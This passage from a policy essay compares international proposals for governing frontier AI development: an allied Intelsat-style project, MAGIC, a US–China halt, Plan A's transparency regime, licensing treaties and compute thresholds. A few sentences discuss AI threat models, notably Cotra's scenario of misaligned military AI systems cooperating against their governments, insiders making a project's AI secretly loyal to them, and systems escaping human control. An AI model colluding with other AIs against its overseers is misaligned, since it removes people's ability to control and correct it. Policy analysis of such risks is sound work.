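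He considers two ways to regulate companies' large training runs. Companies could be required to ask for permission before each run, or the law could allow the runs but make it illegal to produce a system that meaningfully improved the automation of AI research. Requiring permission would be more restrictive, but relying on the law alone would be riskier. In either case, only a handful of companies could afford such runs, so the project could audit each model several times during training or place its own supervisors inside the companies.

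Licensing would be easier for companies to accept because they could keep selling advanced AI. But many of the skills needed for AI research, such as programming and running experiments, are also valuable to ordinary customers, so a company might train a model for permitted work that someone else could later adapt for AI research. MacAskill acknowledges that this danger might be too difficult to manage.

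The draft treaty does not list licensing as a major decision, so the United States could use a simple majority to approve American training runs and refuse those of a British or Dutch company. Like MAGIC, the project would also have a conflict of roles, because it would license its own competitors.

### Belfield's allied partnership

Haydn Belfield, then at the University of Cambridge, proposed a US-led project with less power for the allies in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). The United States, its allies and the leading Western companies would pool money and expertise to train frontier models. Belfield considered three ways of sharing decisions: unanimous consent, one vote per country, and votes weighted partly by each country's contribution. All of them risked deadlock or the United States being outvoted. Belfield therefore expected that the United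 States would make the decisions and only inform or consult its partners.

The partners would have influence because they could withdraw their money, researchers and chip-making equipment, so the United States would have to keep most of them reasonably content. This influence would be strongest while the project was under construction and could decline once the United States had the chips and models it needed. MacAskill's switches and split keys are meant to preserve the partners' influence after that point.

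Belfield mainly compares the AI partnership with the Joint Strike Fighter, the programme that produced the F-35 aircraft. The United States led that programme, and partner countries received technology and contracts partly according to how much they paid. Belfield notes that it became notorious for delays and overspending. The AI partnership's computers would be in the United States, guarded by American security agencies, whereas the Forethought plan would put half of its computers abroad.

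Belfield pairs the partnership with a Secure Chips Agreement, modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries that make advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment would sell them only to states that followed international safety rules. An International AI Agency would help write the rules and check compliance. A state that failed to follow the rules could regain access by complying again.

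The partnership would become exclusive gradually. It would start with a pilot project, in which it ordered the next generation of chips in advance and used them to train one frontier model. If that went well, it would buy each later generation and invite the remaining private and national projects to join. Chip companies might eventually sell their newest products only to the partnership for a set period. Other users would then get older chips, and could train smaller models or build on the partnership's models. Private companies could still legally train frontier models, but they would struggle to get the hardware.

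Controlling the chip supply would be much easier to enforce than a legal ban, because governments would have to watch a few chip suppliers instead of every possible developer. Belfield argues that chips go out of date too quickly for anyone to rely on a stockpile. The monopoly would weaken if developers needed less compute, could train across many sites, or found another source of chips. Belfield acknowledges the first two risks, and in 2024 thought an independent Chinese supply was years, if not decades, away.

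Belfield ranks the partnership above a private or purely national project for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and resistance to misuse. It ranks second to a national project for security and last for feasibility. These rankings are judgements about projects that do not exist, but the reasoning about war is useful. A rival might fear that a single leader would secretly order a surprise attack using advanced AI. An allied project would make such an attack harder, because many governments and companies would learn of the plan. However, allies with no votes might learn of it too late, and half a dozen governments could keep the plan secret if they all supported the attack.

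### Why governments might join

Intelsat for AGI would most obviously benefit the United States by saving it money. Members would invest in proportion to their shares. If countries in good standing received their 10 per cent free, the United States would provide 52/90 of the capital, or about 58 per cent. On a $1 trillion training run, it would pay about $578 billion and save $422 billion. The eight other founders would owe about $167 billion, or $21 billion each if they split it equally. A $21 billion share is around 8 per cent of New Zealand's annual output, so the smaller founders would need much smaller stakes or have to contribute in kind, which the draft treaty allows.

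The United States would also get a more secure supply of chips. According to Forethought's study of Intelsat, the United States could have built communications satellites alone, but its AI industry depends on TSMC in Taiwan and on ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Foreign researchers might be more willing to work for an international project than for one that left their own countries powerless.

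The allies could also make threats. MacAskill lists withholding chip-making equipment, selling it to China instead, closing their markets to American AI and building a rival system. In extreme cases, some countries might threaten to attack American data centres. Belfield also thinks a rival allied project would give the allies some leverage, but considers it a poor second best. Japan and South Korea depend on the United States for protection from China, and Belfield doubts that Britain or France could protect them instead.

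MacAskill replies that the allies' threats might not have to be very credible, because the plan requires little of the United States. These modest demands make an agreement more likely, but they also limit what the allies gain. If the allies demanded more control over American conduct, their threats would have to be more credible.

If American leaders see AI as another technology like electricity or the internet, sharing the cost will matter most to them. If they expect an intelligence explosion, they may accept much larger sacrifices, and other countries may make more extreme threats. MacAskill thinks the second view makes an international project more likely, but that leaders are more likely to hold the first. He suggests making political leaders more aware that an intelligence explosion could be near.

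Other countries would join mainly because they feared being shut out. If the United States built AGI alone, those countries would have little control over it and might lose their power altogether. Founding members would gain a vote, and all members would receive profits and the right to buy advanced chips.

Under the Forethought plan, countries that stayed outside could also benefit if they respected the training limit and did not attack members. They would get cheap but restricted access to models over the internet, trade in AI products, and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the rules would lose these benefits and all AI-related trade with members.

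The plan would divide half of the 10 per cent set aside for countries in good standing equally among them, and half according to population. If every country qualified, India would receive about 0.9 per cent of the project's profits. That could be a fortune if AGI took over most economic activity. But India would get no seat on the board, because the plan reserves seats for countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment. An outsider would also have no obvious way to enforce the promise about sovereignty against the owners of a superintelligence.

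### Why MacAskill hesitates

MacAskill only tentatively supports the plan. He worries that it would create a highly unusual form of government, that bureaucracy would lead to bad decisions, and that the project would concentrate power more than well-regulated private development would. He also expects many of the details to be wrong. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the organisation does not currently plan to continue most of this research.

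He is also less convinced of the plan than when he first wrote it. In a footnote in Forethought's newsletter, he says he now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly mild, and that ordinary commercial incentives would lead companies to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Both changes undermine the case for a monopoly. In a mild explosion, a few months' lead would matter less and governments would have more time to react. If customers rewarded companies for making AI safe, there would be less reason to protect developers from competition.

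In a February 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill said he strongly favoured distributing power. The episode's summary describes the international project primarily as a safer alternative to an American one, not necessarily as the ideal path. The plan is thus more persuasive to someone who expects the US government to take over AGI development than to someone who expects it to stay with several private companies.

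Forethought's 2024 note on a single Western project tentatively concludes that centralisation is probably harmful on balance. It disputes both main benefits MacAskill expects from a monopoly. A single project might prompt China to speed up, which would leave less room to pause, and its weights would be harder to steal but a much more valuable target. Competition also limits each company's power, because a company that stops selling its best models loses customers to its rivals. A single project's internal rules may not limit its power in the same way, because a monopoly could keep its best models to itself and then ignore the rules.

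## Prohibition first, with a joint project later or never

Forethought's doubts about a single project concern who would control it. Advocates of prohibition make the more basic objection that nobody yet knows how to build superintelligence safely, so a different owner or a better voting rule would not remove the danger. They want governments to stop all work past an agreed limit, including work by an international body. Some would consider a joint project after the halt, which could last decades, while others don't commit to one at all.

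### A dilemma about the limit

Every exclusive design needs a limit that only one body may cross. If governments set it so low that crossing it is certainly harmless, they will want to cross it themselves for medicine, defence or other purposes they consider essential. If nobody can be sure that crossing a higher limit is safe, the international body cannot be sure either, and a system that escapes human control is equally dangerous whether it came from a treaty organisation or a company.

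A ban that applies to everyone would also be easier for a government to defend to its citizens. Most countries think of themselves as responsible, so a government would have more trouble telling its citizens that a technology is too dangerous for their own country but not for somebody else.

A low limit is easier to defend than this suggests. Many laws include a safety margin, and most drivers accept speed limits even though going slightly faster would usually do no harm. Governments have also accepted unequal bans. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-armed states, and almost every country has joined it. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, have the World Health Organization's permission to keep live smallpox virus. But scientists already had a good understanding of smallpox when it was restricted, and nobody asks the two laboratories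 to make a more dangerous virus, whereas an exclusive AI developer would be exempt so that it could build something new.

Supporters of a consortium reply that, with a high limit, the danger depends on how a developer works. A laboratory without rivals can raise capability in small steps, test after each one and stop if something looks wrong, whereas a company that stops may lose its customers to a competitor that continues.

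A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose each step past the limit has a probability *p* of causing a disaster, and that a careful developer spots and fixes a fraction *w* of the faults that would have caused one. Over *n* independent steps:

chance of disaster = 1 − (1 − p(1 − w))ⁿ

The table uses a *p* of 2 per cent and ten steps per developer. These figures are only illustrative.

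| Who goes past the limit | No faults spotted in time | Careful developer spots nine in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Five rivals who ignore warnings | 64% | 64% |
| One careful developer | 18% | 2% |
| Nobody | 0% | 0% |

The single developer is safer than the rivals even if it detects no dangerous systems, because it makes fewer attempts. The real gap would be smaller, since rivals use similar methods and would probably share many faults. So who builds matters, but a ban that holds is safer still. The careful developer comes close to that level of safety only if dangerous systems show warning signs. The ban's risk is zero only if it stops secret projects.

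There is little reason to count on such warnings. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, the former British defence secretary Des Browne recalls that some scientists feared the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extremely unlikely and went ahead. AI developers have no theory for calculating the risk from superintelligence, so a consortium would have to rely on noticing trouble as it arose.

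Supporters of a consortium also say that safety researchers need capable systems to study, because some faults may not appear in weaker ones. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) share much of this premise in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, but draw the opposite conclusion. They expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. Building such a system to study it would therefore already risk that failure.

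Research on less capable systems could continue under a ban. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models, many of which took more computing power to train than their proposed agreement would allow for new ones. Safety researchers would therefore have plenty to study for some years, but they could not study the systems that worry them most.

### The consortium missing from the 2023 treaty

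Miotti's policy paper *Taking control* would exempt MAGIC from the global ban. The draft treaty that accompanied it, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, contains no such exemption and does not mention MAGIC. Each member state would prohibit civilian and military development of AI above the moratorium threshold. A separate clause would ban AGI and superintelligence regardless of how much computing power they required. The treaty defines AGI as human-level performance "at a wide variety of intellectual tasks", a standard that today's strongest models arguably meet.

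The ban would also cover possession and use, so it would apply to models that companies had already trained. By outside estimates, GPT-4 took about twenty times the treaty's initial compute limit to train, so governments would have had to withdraw it. MAGIC's researchers, however, were supposed to start from systems of about that strength.

The treaty leaves room for a joint project later. Members would promise to negotiate in good faith about a new international agency, whose main job would be to verify that states comply with the treaty. The agency would also study very powerful AI and how to control it. It could lift the moratorium once it had "compelling evidence" that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

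Until then, the agency would have no clear right to train the systems it was meant to understand, because the country hosting its laboratory would have promised to prohibit such training on its territory. The agency could work with smaller models and theory, or the negotiators could write an exemption into its founding agreement. An exemption would bring back MAGIC and the dilemma. Any member could leave on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests, and a government that distrusted the exempt laboratory might well decide that.

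### A halt led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has studied the risks of superintelligence for more than two decades. They considered a joint global project as a response to those risks but rejected it for now, because no regulator or international body knows how to align advanced AI any better than the companies do.

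Their agreement would begin with the United States and China. They estimated in November 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. The two governments would therefore recruit other states with offers of security and access to AI infrastructure, and would pressure those that refused. They could start with sanctions and, in an extreme case, disrupt a project directly.

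An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. It could later admit other states with significant power or influence over AI development, but it would stay small so that it could change the rules quickly. This is as unequal as the Forethought plan, but the United States would share control of a ban equally with China, whereas the Forethought plan would give it 52 per cent of a company. But the council could act quickly only when its members agreed. If neither country could outvote the other, a quarrel over Taiwan or trade could prevent them from tightening a limit that had become too loose.

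The coalition would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and supervise somewhat smaller ones. Scher and colleagues want to stop well short of superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research. People could keep using current AI, and companies could develop narrow products such as self-driving cars.

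### Why the halt would cover research

A limit on computing power would not be enough, because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. Scher and colleagues put the rate at threefold a year, close to the figure that Ho and colleagues cited. If training some dangerous system takes 10,000 chips today, then the number needed after *t* years, for a training run of the same length, is:

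chips needed = 10,000 ÷ 3ᵗ

That comes to about 120 chips after four years and two after eight. Inspectors can watch large data centres, but they could not watch every pair of chips in the world, and Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to try. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the required operations about sevenfold, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

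The coalition would therefore restrict research that led towards superintelligence or made violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues believe that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that supervised training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would be a sign of forbidden research.

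Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. The research restrictions are also the part of their plan that fits least well with an exclusive developer, because MAGIC's scientists would be looking for new designs, and any design that did more with less computing power would make the ban harder to enforce if it leaked. A halt that applied to everyone would slow both the discovery and the spread of such knowledge. But it would leave the coalition without a more advanced system of its own if a secret project succeeded, which is one of the reasons Ho and colleagues gave for a Frontier AI Collaborative.

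### How long to wait

The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues think that five years could reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so they would prepare for a long halt even if world leaders later decided that a shorter one was acceptable. They suggest several conditions for lifting it, including a strong record in alignment research and the creation of a "globally-monitored AI development project". This project is the only part of their plan that resembles a consortium, but it need not belong to an international body or have a monopoly, because other countries could monitor a national or private laboratory.

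MacAskill proposes pausing later instead, when AI systems can do much of the safety research. Scher and colleagues accept that something like this might work if developers were far more cautious than they were in 2025. But they call it an irresponsible gamble, because early AGIs might be too weak to solve the problem quickly and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. People would also have to align the early systems or get useful work out of misaligned ones, and know that they had succeeded. MacAskill is more optimistic about controlling early systems, but no one has tested either view on systems that can do all of the safety research.

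A later pause would also need stricter enforcement. Once a model can do much of the work of AI development, its owner can use it to find more efficient algorithms without training a larger model. Scher and colleagues point out that governments would then have to control how people ran existing models, a much more invasive task than supervising new training. They thought their agreement would be sufficient if states adopted it in 2025, but warned that technical progress could make it less effective.

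Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the MIRI agreement would sacrifice useful AI capabilities, hurt industry and financial markets, and give up America's technological lead. The Forethought plan would give the United States a controlling stake in return for its cooperation, but under the MIRI agreement both the United States and China would gain only safety from a danger that many of their leaders do not believe in. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the agreement does not exist, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

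### Exemptions by vote

MIRI's ban could allow exceptions. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an International Superintelligence Agency with divisions for tracking chips, checking their use and controlling research. None of the divisions initially listed would build AI. But the agency's Executive Council could exempt work such as safety evaluations and medical technology if the Director-General considered it safe. Some exemptions could allow training runs above the limit, under the agency's supervision.

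This Council would be larger than the one Scher and colleagues propose. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat, and other states would fill ten elected seats. Each member would have one vote, and an exemption would need a two-thirds majority, or ten of the 15 votes. The ten elected members could therefore approve an exemption over the objections of the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France. A two-thirds majority could also replace a Director-General who refused to call the work safe. The permanent members would hardly sign a treaty on those terms, so they would probably insist on a veto.

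The draft treaty still forbids superintelligence "by any means". The agency would approve particular activities instead of giving one institution a permanent right to cross the limit. But the Director-General would still have to judge whether a medical model above the limit was safe, with no better theory for doing so than MAGIC's scientists would have.

### Proving safety without building

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, asked how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without building it first. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Ball argued that such a ban would require an officially approved place to build it,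 and so would lead to a consortium of governments. Ball called this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence", because governments already have armies and police.

Ball is right that a ban that ends only when a scientific test is passed needs some way to carry out that test. But safety can sometimes be established before anything is built, as when physicists in 1945 used calculations to settle whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. If alignment researchers developed a comparable theory and checked it on weaker systems, governments could decide whether to lift the ban without building a prototype. If no such theory is possible, the ban might become permanent. Many supporters of prohibition would prefer that to gambling on safety, but the statement appears to promise a temporary ban.

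Scher and colleagues share part of Ball's concern about power. They warn that an aligned superintelligence could give its owners unrivalled economic and military strength, and that if a private company built it under current conditions, between one and ten people might control it. They propose delaying superintelligence until better institutions exist, whereas Ball opposes the ban.

Anthony Aguirre avoids much of the problem by proposing that developers build other kinds of AI. Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, the American non-profit that organised the 2025 statement. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay Aguirre published the same year, argues for preventing the development of AGI as well as superintelligence. It uses "AGI" to mean "autonomous general intelligence", a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Developers could still build powerful tools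 that lacked at least one of these traits. For example, a protein-folding program is highly intelligent in its field but not general, and a capable general assistant need not act autonomously.

Aguirre would enforce this with limits on computing power, safety rules that became stricter as systems became more dangerous, and heavy legal liability for developers who combined all three properties. If tools could provide most of the medicines and economic growth that people want from AI, there would be less pressure to create an exclusive developer. But a tool may not remain a tool, because a user can connect a general model to software that lets it plan and act for hours. Companies already sell systems of this kind.

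In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination that leaders made at the United Nations in September, but said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

### What Miotti asks for now

Andrea Miotti helped write MAGIC and then, in *A Narrow Path*, moved the joint laboratory to a later stage. Miotti's public appeals in 2026 concentrate on the ban. In June, *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) called an international prohibition "the only solution" and did not propose a consortium. Under this plan, the United States would ban superintelligence at home and then work with other countries on a treaty. Members would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence to deter anyone outside the treaty. In September, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent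 AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments to act without waiting for "another warning shot".

Part of the June article is an argument against MAGIC as well as against private companies. Miotti wrote that no country has an interest in anyone, "including itself", developing superintelligence. Miotti also wrote that no technical method of controlling it is in sight, and an international laboratory would lack such a method too.

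Miotti has not ruled out a joint project, however. In an online reply about what ControlAI would do if its campaign succeeded, Miotti wrote that the next task would be to build institutions for living with very powerful AI, and that it was "unclear to us" whether this would eventually include developing superintelligence safely. A global ban would have to come first either way. Miotti presented the exclusive laboratory as part of the solution in 2023, but now treats it as something that might follow a ban.

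ControlAI is mainly a campaign group, and a ban alone is easier to campaign for than a ban combined with a new laboratory. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, estimate that $50 million a year would give the group a concrete chance of securing an international prohibition within a few years. Legislators have begun to take up the idea, and Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports on bills in the United States and Britain.

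National bans might come first, but they would not be enough. Browne wants Britain to prohibit superintelligence at home and then build a coalition for a global ban. Britain could set an example, but if an American pause would gain only about six months, a British one would gain very little until the United States and China joined. Miotti cites nuclear non-proliferation as a precedent for such cooperation. Although no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, the Non-Proliferation Treaty left five countries with their weapons, and India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have them too. That record may be tolerable for bombs, which stay under human command. Advocates of prohibition believe that a single superintelligence could be fatal, so their ban would have to work much better.

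## The case for several developers under common rules

Some people want international limits on AI but reject both a permanent ban and a single developer. They expect someone to build superintelligence eventually, and think it would be safer for many companies and countries to work toward it slowly and in public view.

The most detailed plan of this kind is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. It recommends a policy called Plan A and describes how that policy might play out. In this scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* puts the chance of something like this happening at 5 to 20 per cent.

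### How Plan A would work

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, described four principles in an 80,000 Hours interview (summarised in Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Governments would prevent an intelligence explosion, so that AI improved every year but never suddenly. Companies would publish almost everything about how they train their models. Other companies and countries would use that knowledge to catch up with the leaders. States would be able to destroy one another's new data centres if the deal collapsed.

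The second principle goes much further than ordinary disclosure. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) describes it as letting anyone see roughly what a company's own researchers see, including training code and model designs, and run the same experiments. Customers' conversations would stay private. Companies would also keep their trained models private, because Plan A would ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

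MAGIC would keep its research secret, whereas Plan A would use publication to prevent a monopoly. Kokotajlo says it would be terrible for a few chief executives, or one president, to control the only armies of brilliant AI systems. If nobody could keep a discovery secret, dozens of companies could reach the frontier. Their products would be similar, and customers could read how each company trained its model, just as they now read the ingredients on food.

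Plan A has no global regulator. Each country would regulate its own companies and let other countries check the results. The United States and China would start, and every country with a major AI programme or an important part of the chip supply chain would eventually join. Kokotajlo argues that checking is feasible because about 99 per cent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre.

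Belfield estimated that international rules could focus on the five to ten biggest companies. Plan A would start with a similar number, but if it worked, regulators would have to monitor dozens of frontier companies. Publication would let academics and competitors do some of that monitoring.

Under Plan A, countries would pause AI development in the mid-2030s at systems that outperform top human experts. Kokotajlo thinks a decade of research by humans alone would probably not solve alignment, but that a billion trustworthy AIs, each thinking 100 times faster than a person, might solve it in a few years. If they failed, the pause could continue indefinitely. The plan depends on those AIs being trustworthy, which is part of what they would be trying to establish. Even if governments adopted the plan, Kokotajlo would put the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent.

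The fourth principle deals with a danger that the delay itself creates. Companies would keep buying chips during the pause, so if the deal collapsed, the race would resume at a higher speed. Kokotajlo expects that the racers might have ten or even 100 times as much computing power as before. If the world's supply doubled every year, then:

computing power after *t* years = 2ᵗ × the starting amount

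It would be ten times larger after 3.3 years and 100 times larger after 6.6. Under Plan A, a collapse would therefore lead to the destruction of every data centre built since the deal. The AI Futures Project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". It resembles MAIM, except that states would agree in advance to make themselves vulnerable.

Published research would still be available after the chips were destroyed. A race that restarted in 2036 would begin with 2029 hardware but several more years of better algorithms, which every government would have. Scher and colleagues would restrict such research for this reason. Under Plan A, governments would try to get most of their progress from larger training runs instead of new algorithms, but they could not keep a new algorithm from spreading.

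### A deal without a way to settle disputes

The LessWrong post *ai 2040 is it actually a deal* argues that Plan A is only half an agreement, because it explains how countries would see each other's research and could destroy each other's computers, but not how they would decide what to forbid. In the scenario, a training method becomes unacceptable when most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe. The post contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, whose members agreed on procedures for settling disputes before any arose.

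The gap matters more because a country whose economy relied less on AI chips could trigger the destruction to weaken a rival, or an unstable leader could trigger it for no good reason. As with MAIM, the evidence of danger would be ambiguous, because radar can detect a missile launch but not dangerous AI research.

One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better system. The author also argued that transparency and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present situation even if countries had to improvise in each dispute. That may be true, but a treaty that would make two rivals' economies vulnerable to each other should do more than improve on the present situation. The Forethought plan at least specifies who votes on what, although its rules favour the United States.

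Critics can find such gaps partly because Plan A is so specific. In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) points out that nobody has publicly worked through a competing proposal in nearly as much depth, and would like to see others try. A year-by-year account of MAGIC might well reveal as many problems, such as how its members would close the existing companies.

### Licences instead of a monopoly

The conditional AI safety treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues proposed in March 2025, is more modest. It would not create a laboratory or give anyone an exclusive right to develop frontier AI. Developers could cross a compute threshold only under rigorous oversight, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks became unacceptable. Britain, Japan and several other countries already have such institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models. Like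 the two-threshold designs, the treaty has a danger threshold, but it has no moratorium threshold.

Auditors would test each developer's models for dangerous abilities, check whether thieves could steal the models, and study how the company manages risk. For the study of risk management, Scholefield and colleagues point to the IAEA, whose experts visit nuclear plants, read the emergency procedures and interview staff about their attitudes to safety.

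Security rules might prevent an institute from closely inspecting models built abroad, so the institutes would probably have to accept one another's results. A government could then protect its own frontier company by auditing it leniently. An exclusive developer would remove this temptation, since no member state would have its own frontier company to protect.

Testing is also an immature science. If a model fails a test of whether it can help make a biological weapon, it is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Small changes in the wording of a question can alter the result. Britain's institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. The network would therefore have to halt profitable projects on incomplete evidence, over the objections of companies and perhaps their governments. An exclusive developer would have the same poor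 tests, but its managers would face less commercial pressure to treat a doubtful result as evidence of safety.

### A joint developer with competitors

Countries could also build frontier AI together without forbidding anyone else to do so. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries that have good researchers and substantial computing power but cannot keep up with the frontier alone. Its 29 authors, who include Yoshua Bengio, worry that such countries will have to depend on American or Chinese AI or fall behind economically and militarily.

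The partnership would have a few main sites, and members could contribute money, computers, data or staff. Appointed managers would run it under the members' oversight, without waiting for every member to agree on each decision. It would try new methods instead of matching its rivals' spending, and reliability would be one of its attractions. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the hardware and electricity for a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, a cost that a group of countries could afford more easily than a single country could.

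They argue that the partnership "need not dominate the frontier" to be useful. A somewhat weaker model could still give members guaranteed access and a stronger position in negotiations. But the model could not be much weaker, and in October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had about 7 per cent as much AI computing power as the United States.

Abecassis and colleagues show that governments can share ownership of a public-spirited laboratory without giving it a monopoly, but their plan places no limits on other developers. They hope that competition for scarce researchers would encourage rivals to behave more responsibly. However, another well-funded laboratory could also intensify the race. The partnership would fit better as one of several licensed developers under a treaty like the one Scholefield and colleagues propose.

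### Power, mistakes and comparison

Opponents of an exclusive developer mainly fear that it would concentrate power. Forethought warns, in its note on a single Western project, that insiders could secretly make the project's AI loyal to themselves, and that few outsiders would have the expertise to notice. Defenders reply that an international body would have more internal opposition than a national one. Abecassis and colleagues similarly argue that the members of their partnership would have different interests, so they would find it hard to agree to withhold a technology from everyone else. Competition does not guarantee dispersed power either. The leading companies are only months apart, but Cotra (2026) warns in *Could a company overpower nations?* that the leader could gain unprecedented power, especially during an intelligence explosion. This is a strong argument against an unregulated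 race but a weaker one against Plan A, which would prevent the explosion and publish the research. A commenter on the LessWrong post doubts that Plan A's protections would last, because the governments in charge could agree to drop them. The members of an exclusive developer could do the same, and there would be no independent companies left to object.

A monopoly would also leave nobody trying other methods if its scientists misunderstood how to align AI. If each of five developers independently has a 10 per cent chance of a serious error, the chance that all five make one is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, but the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. For a single developer, both figures are 10 per cent. Five developers are therefore better if the world needs only one of them to get it right, and worse if one failure could destroy everyone. Defenders of the monopoly believe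 the second case applies to superintelligence. They can add that real developers are not independent. Cotra expects companies and armies to train their AI in broadly similar ways, and describes how misaligned American and Chinese military systems might cooperate against both governments. MAGIC's fallback network of laboratories could preserve some variety of methods within a monopoly.

The loss of comparison is harder to repair. Rival companies have a reason to examine each other's systems and publish safety research that makes them look more responsible. With one developer, outsiders could not easily tell whether a delay was prudent or incompetent, or whether others would have avoided a risk that the developer's scientists called unavoidable. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage argues for merging the leading projects and suggests replacements for this outside pressure. Government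 specialists would regularly try to break into the project, and strong whistleblower protections would let staff contradict false claims by their leaders. These measures would be better at exposing theft and lies than at exposing an honest mistake shared by everyone inside. Plan A's transparency would do more, because outsiders could rerun the experiments, but publishing a monopoly's methods would also make them available to the secret projects that the monopoly was meant to prevent.

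### What exclusivity adds and what it costs

An exclusive right would end competition at the frontier, whereas licensing would only restrain it. Under licensing, or under the shared limits that some AI companies have proposed, companies would still want to be first to each newly permitted level of capability and would lobby for higher limits. Stopping all of them at once would require regulators in several countries to act together, while a sole developer could decide to stop on its own. Brundage argues that if the sole developer were far enough ahead, a small project could not catch up even by ignoring safety altogether. A sole developer could also bring together experts who are now scattered across projects. The best security engineer, for example, helps only one project, which may not be the one with the most dangerous model.

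The size of this benefit depends on how well rules could restrain competition without a monopoly. Forethought thinks governments could feasibly control the worst effects of racing between Western companies, and notes that teams within a single project might race each other too. Plan A would reduce the rewards of racing because companies would have to share their breakthroughs. But they would still compete for customers and computing power, and a few months' head start can be valuable even when the method is public.

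An exclusive developer would not have to sell its best models, so the public would lose some access to advanced AI. Forethought suggests letting many firms adapt the developer's models and sell access to them. That would restore competition in services but leave the firms dependent on one supplier, which could change its terms. Countries that now host AI companies would also lose the ability to develop a replacement quickly if the exclusive developer failed.

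Spreading AI widely would remove a fallback if the agreement broke down. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes this fallback for a world without a global pause. The most safety-minded companies, if they were ahead, would pause together for as long as their lead lasted and spend that time on alignment. Under Plan A, dozens of companies would have caught up with the leaders, so no careful group would have a lead if the deal collapsed. An exclusive developer that had stayed well ahead of everyone else would still have one, provided that nobody had stolen its models.

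## Where the line of exclusivity would be drawn

An exclusive right to develop frontier AI would begin at the moratorium threshold, and proposed thresholds range from about 10²³ to 10²⁷ FLOP of training compute. A limit of 10²³ would stop companies from training even a model like GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, while a limit of 10²⁷ would let them repeat every publicly known training run.

A rule of thumb shows what these numbers mean for a developer:

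training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, each a word or part of a word. For every token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it. A model with 70 billion parameters that learns from 2 trillion tokens therefore takes:

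6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP

That is just under 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in several proposals. Training the same model on 15 trillion tokens would take 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than six times the limit. A developer who wanted to use all 15 trillion tokens could comply by shrinking the model to 10 billion parameters, which would take 9 × 10²³ FLOP. Because the limit restricts model size and data together, the developer can choose which to reduce.

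### The proposed limits

The table compares the main proposals. Anthony Aguirre's *How to not build AGI*, from *Keep the Future Human*, does not propose an exclusive developer, but it is the only proposal that also limits how fast a finished model may run.

| Proposal | Oversight begins at | Barred above | Known models above the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | "Frontier Threshold", no figure | "Horizon Threshold"; the suggested limit is 10²⁴ | 50 to 100 |
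| *Taking control* (Miotti) | Danger threshold, no figure | 10²⁴, except inside MAGIC | 50 to 100 |
| MIRI agreement (Scher and colleagues) | 10²² | 10²⁴, or 10²³ for further training of existing models | 50 to 100 |
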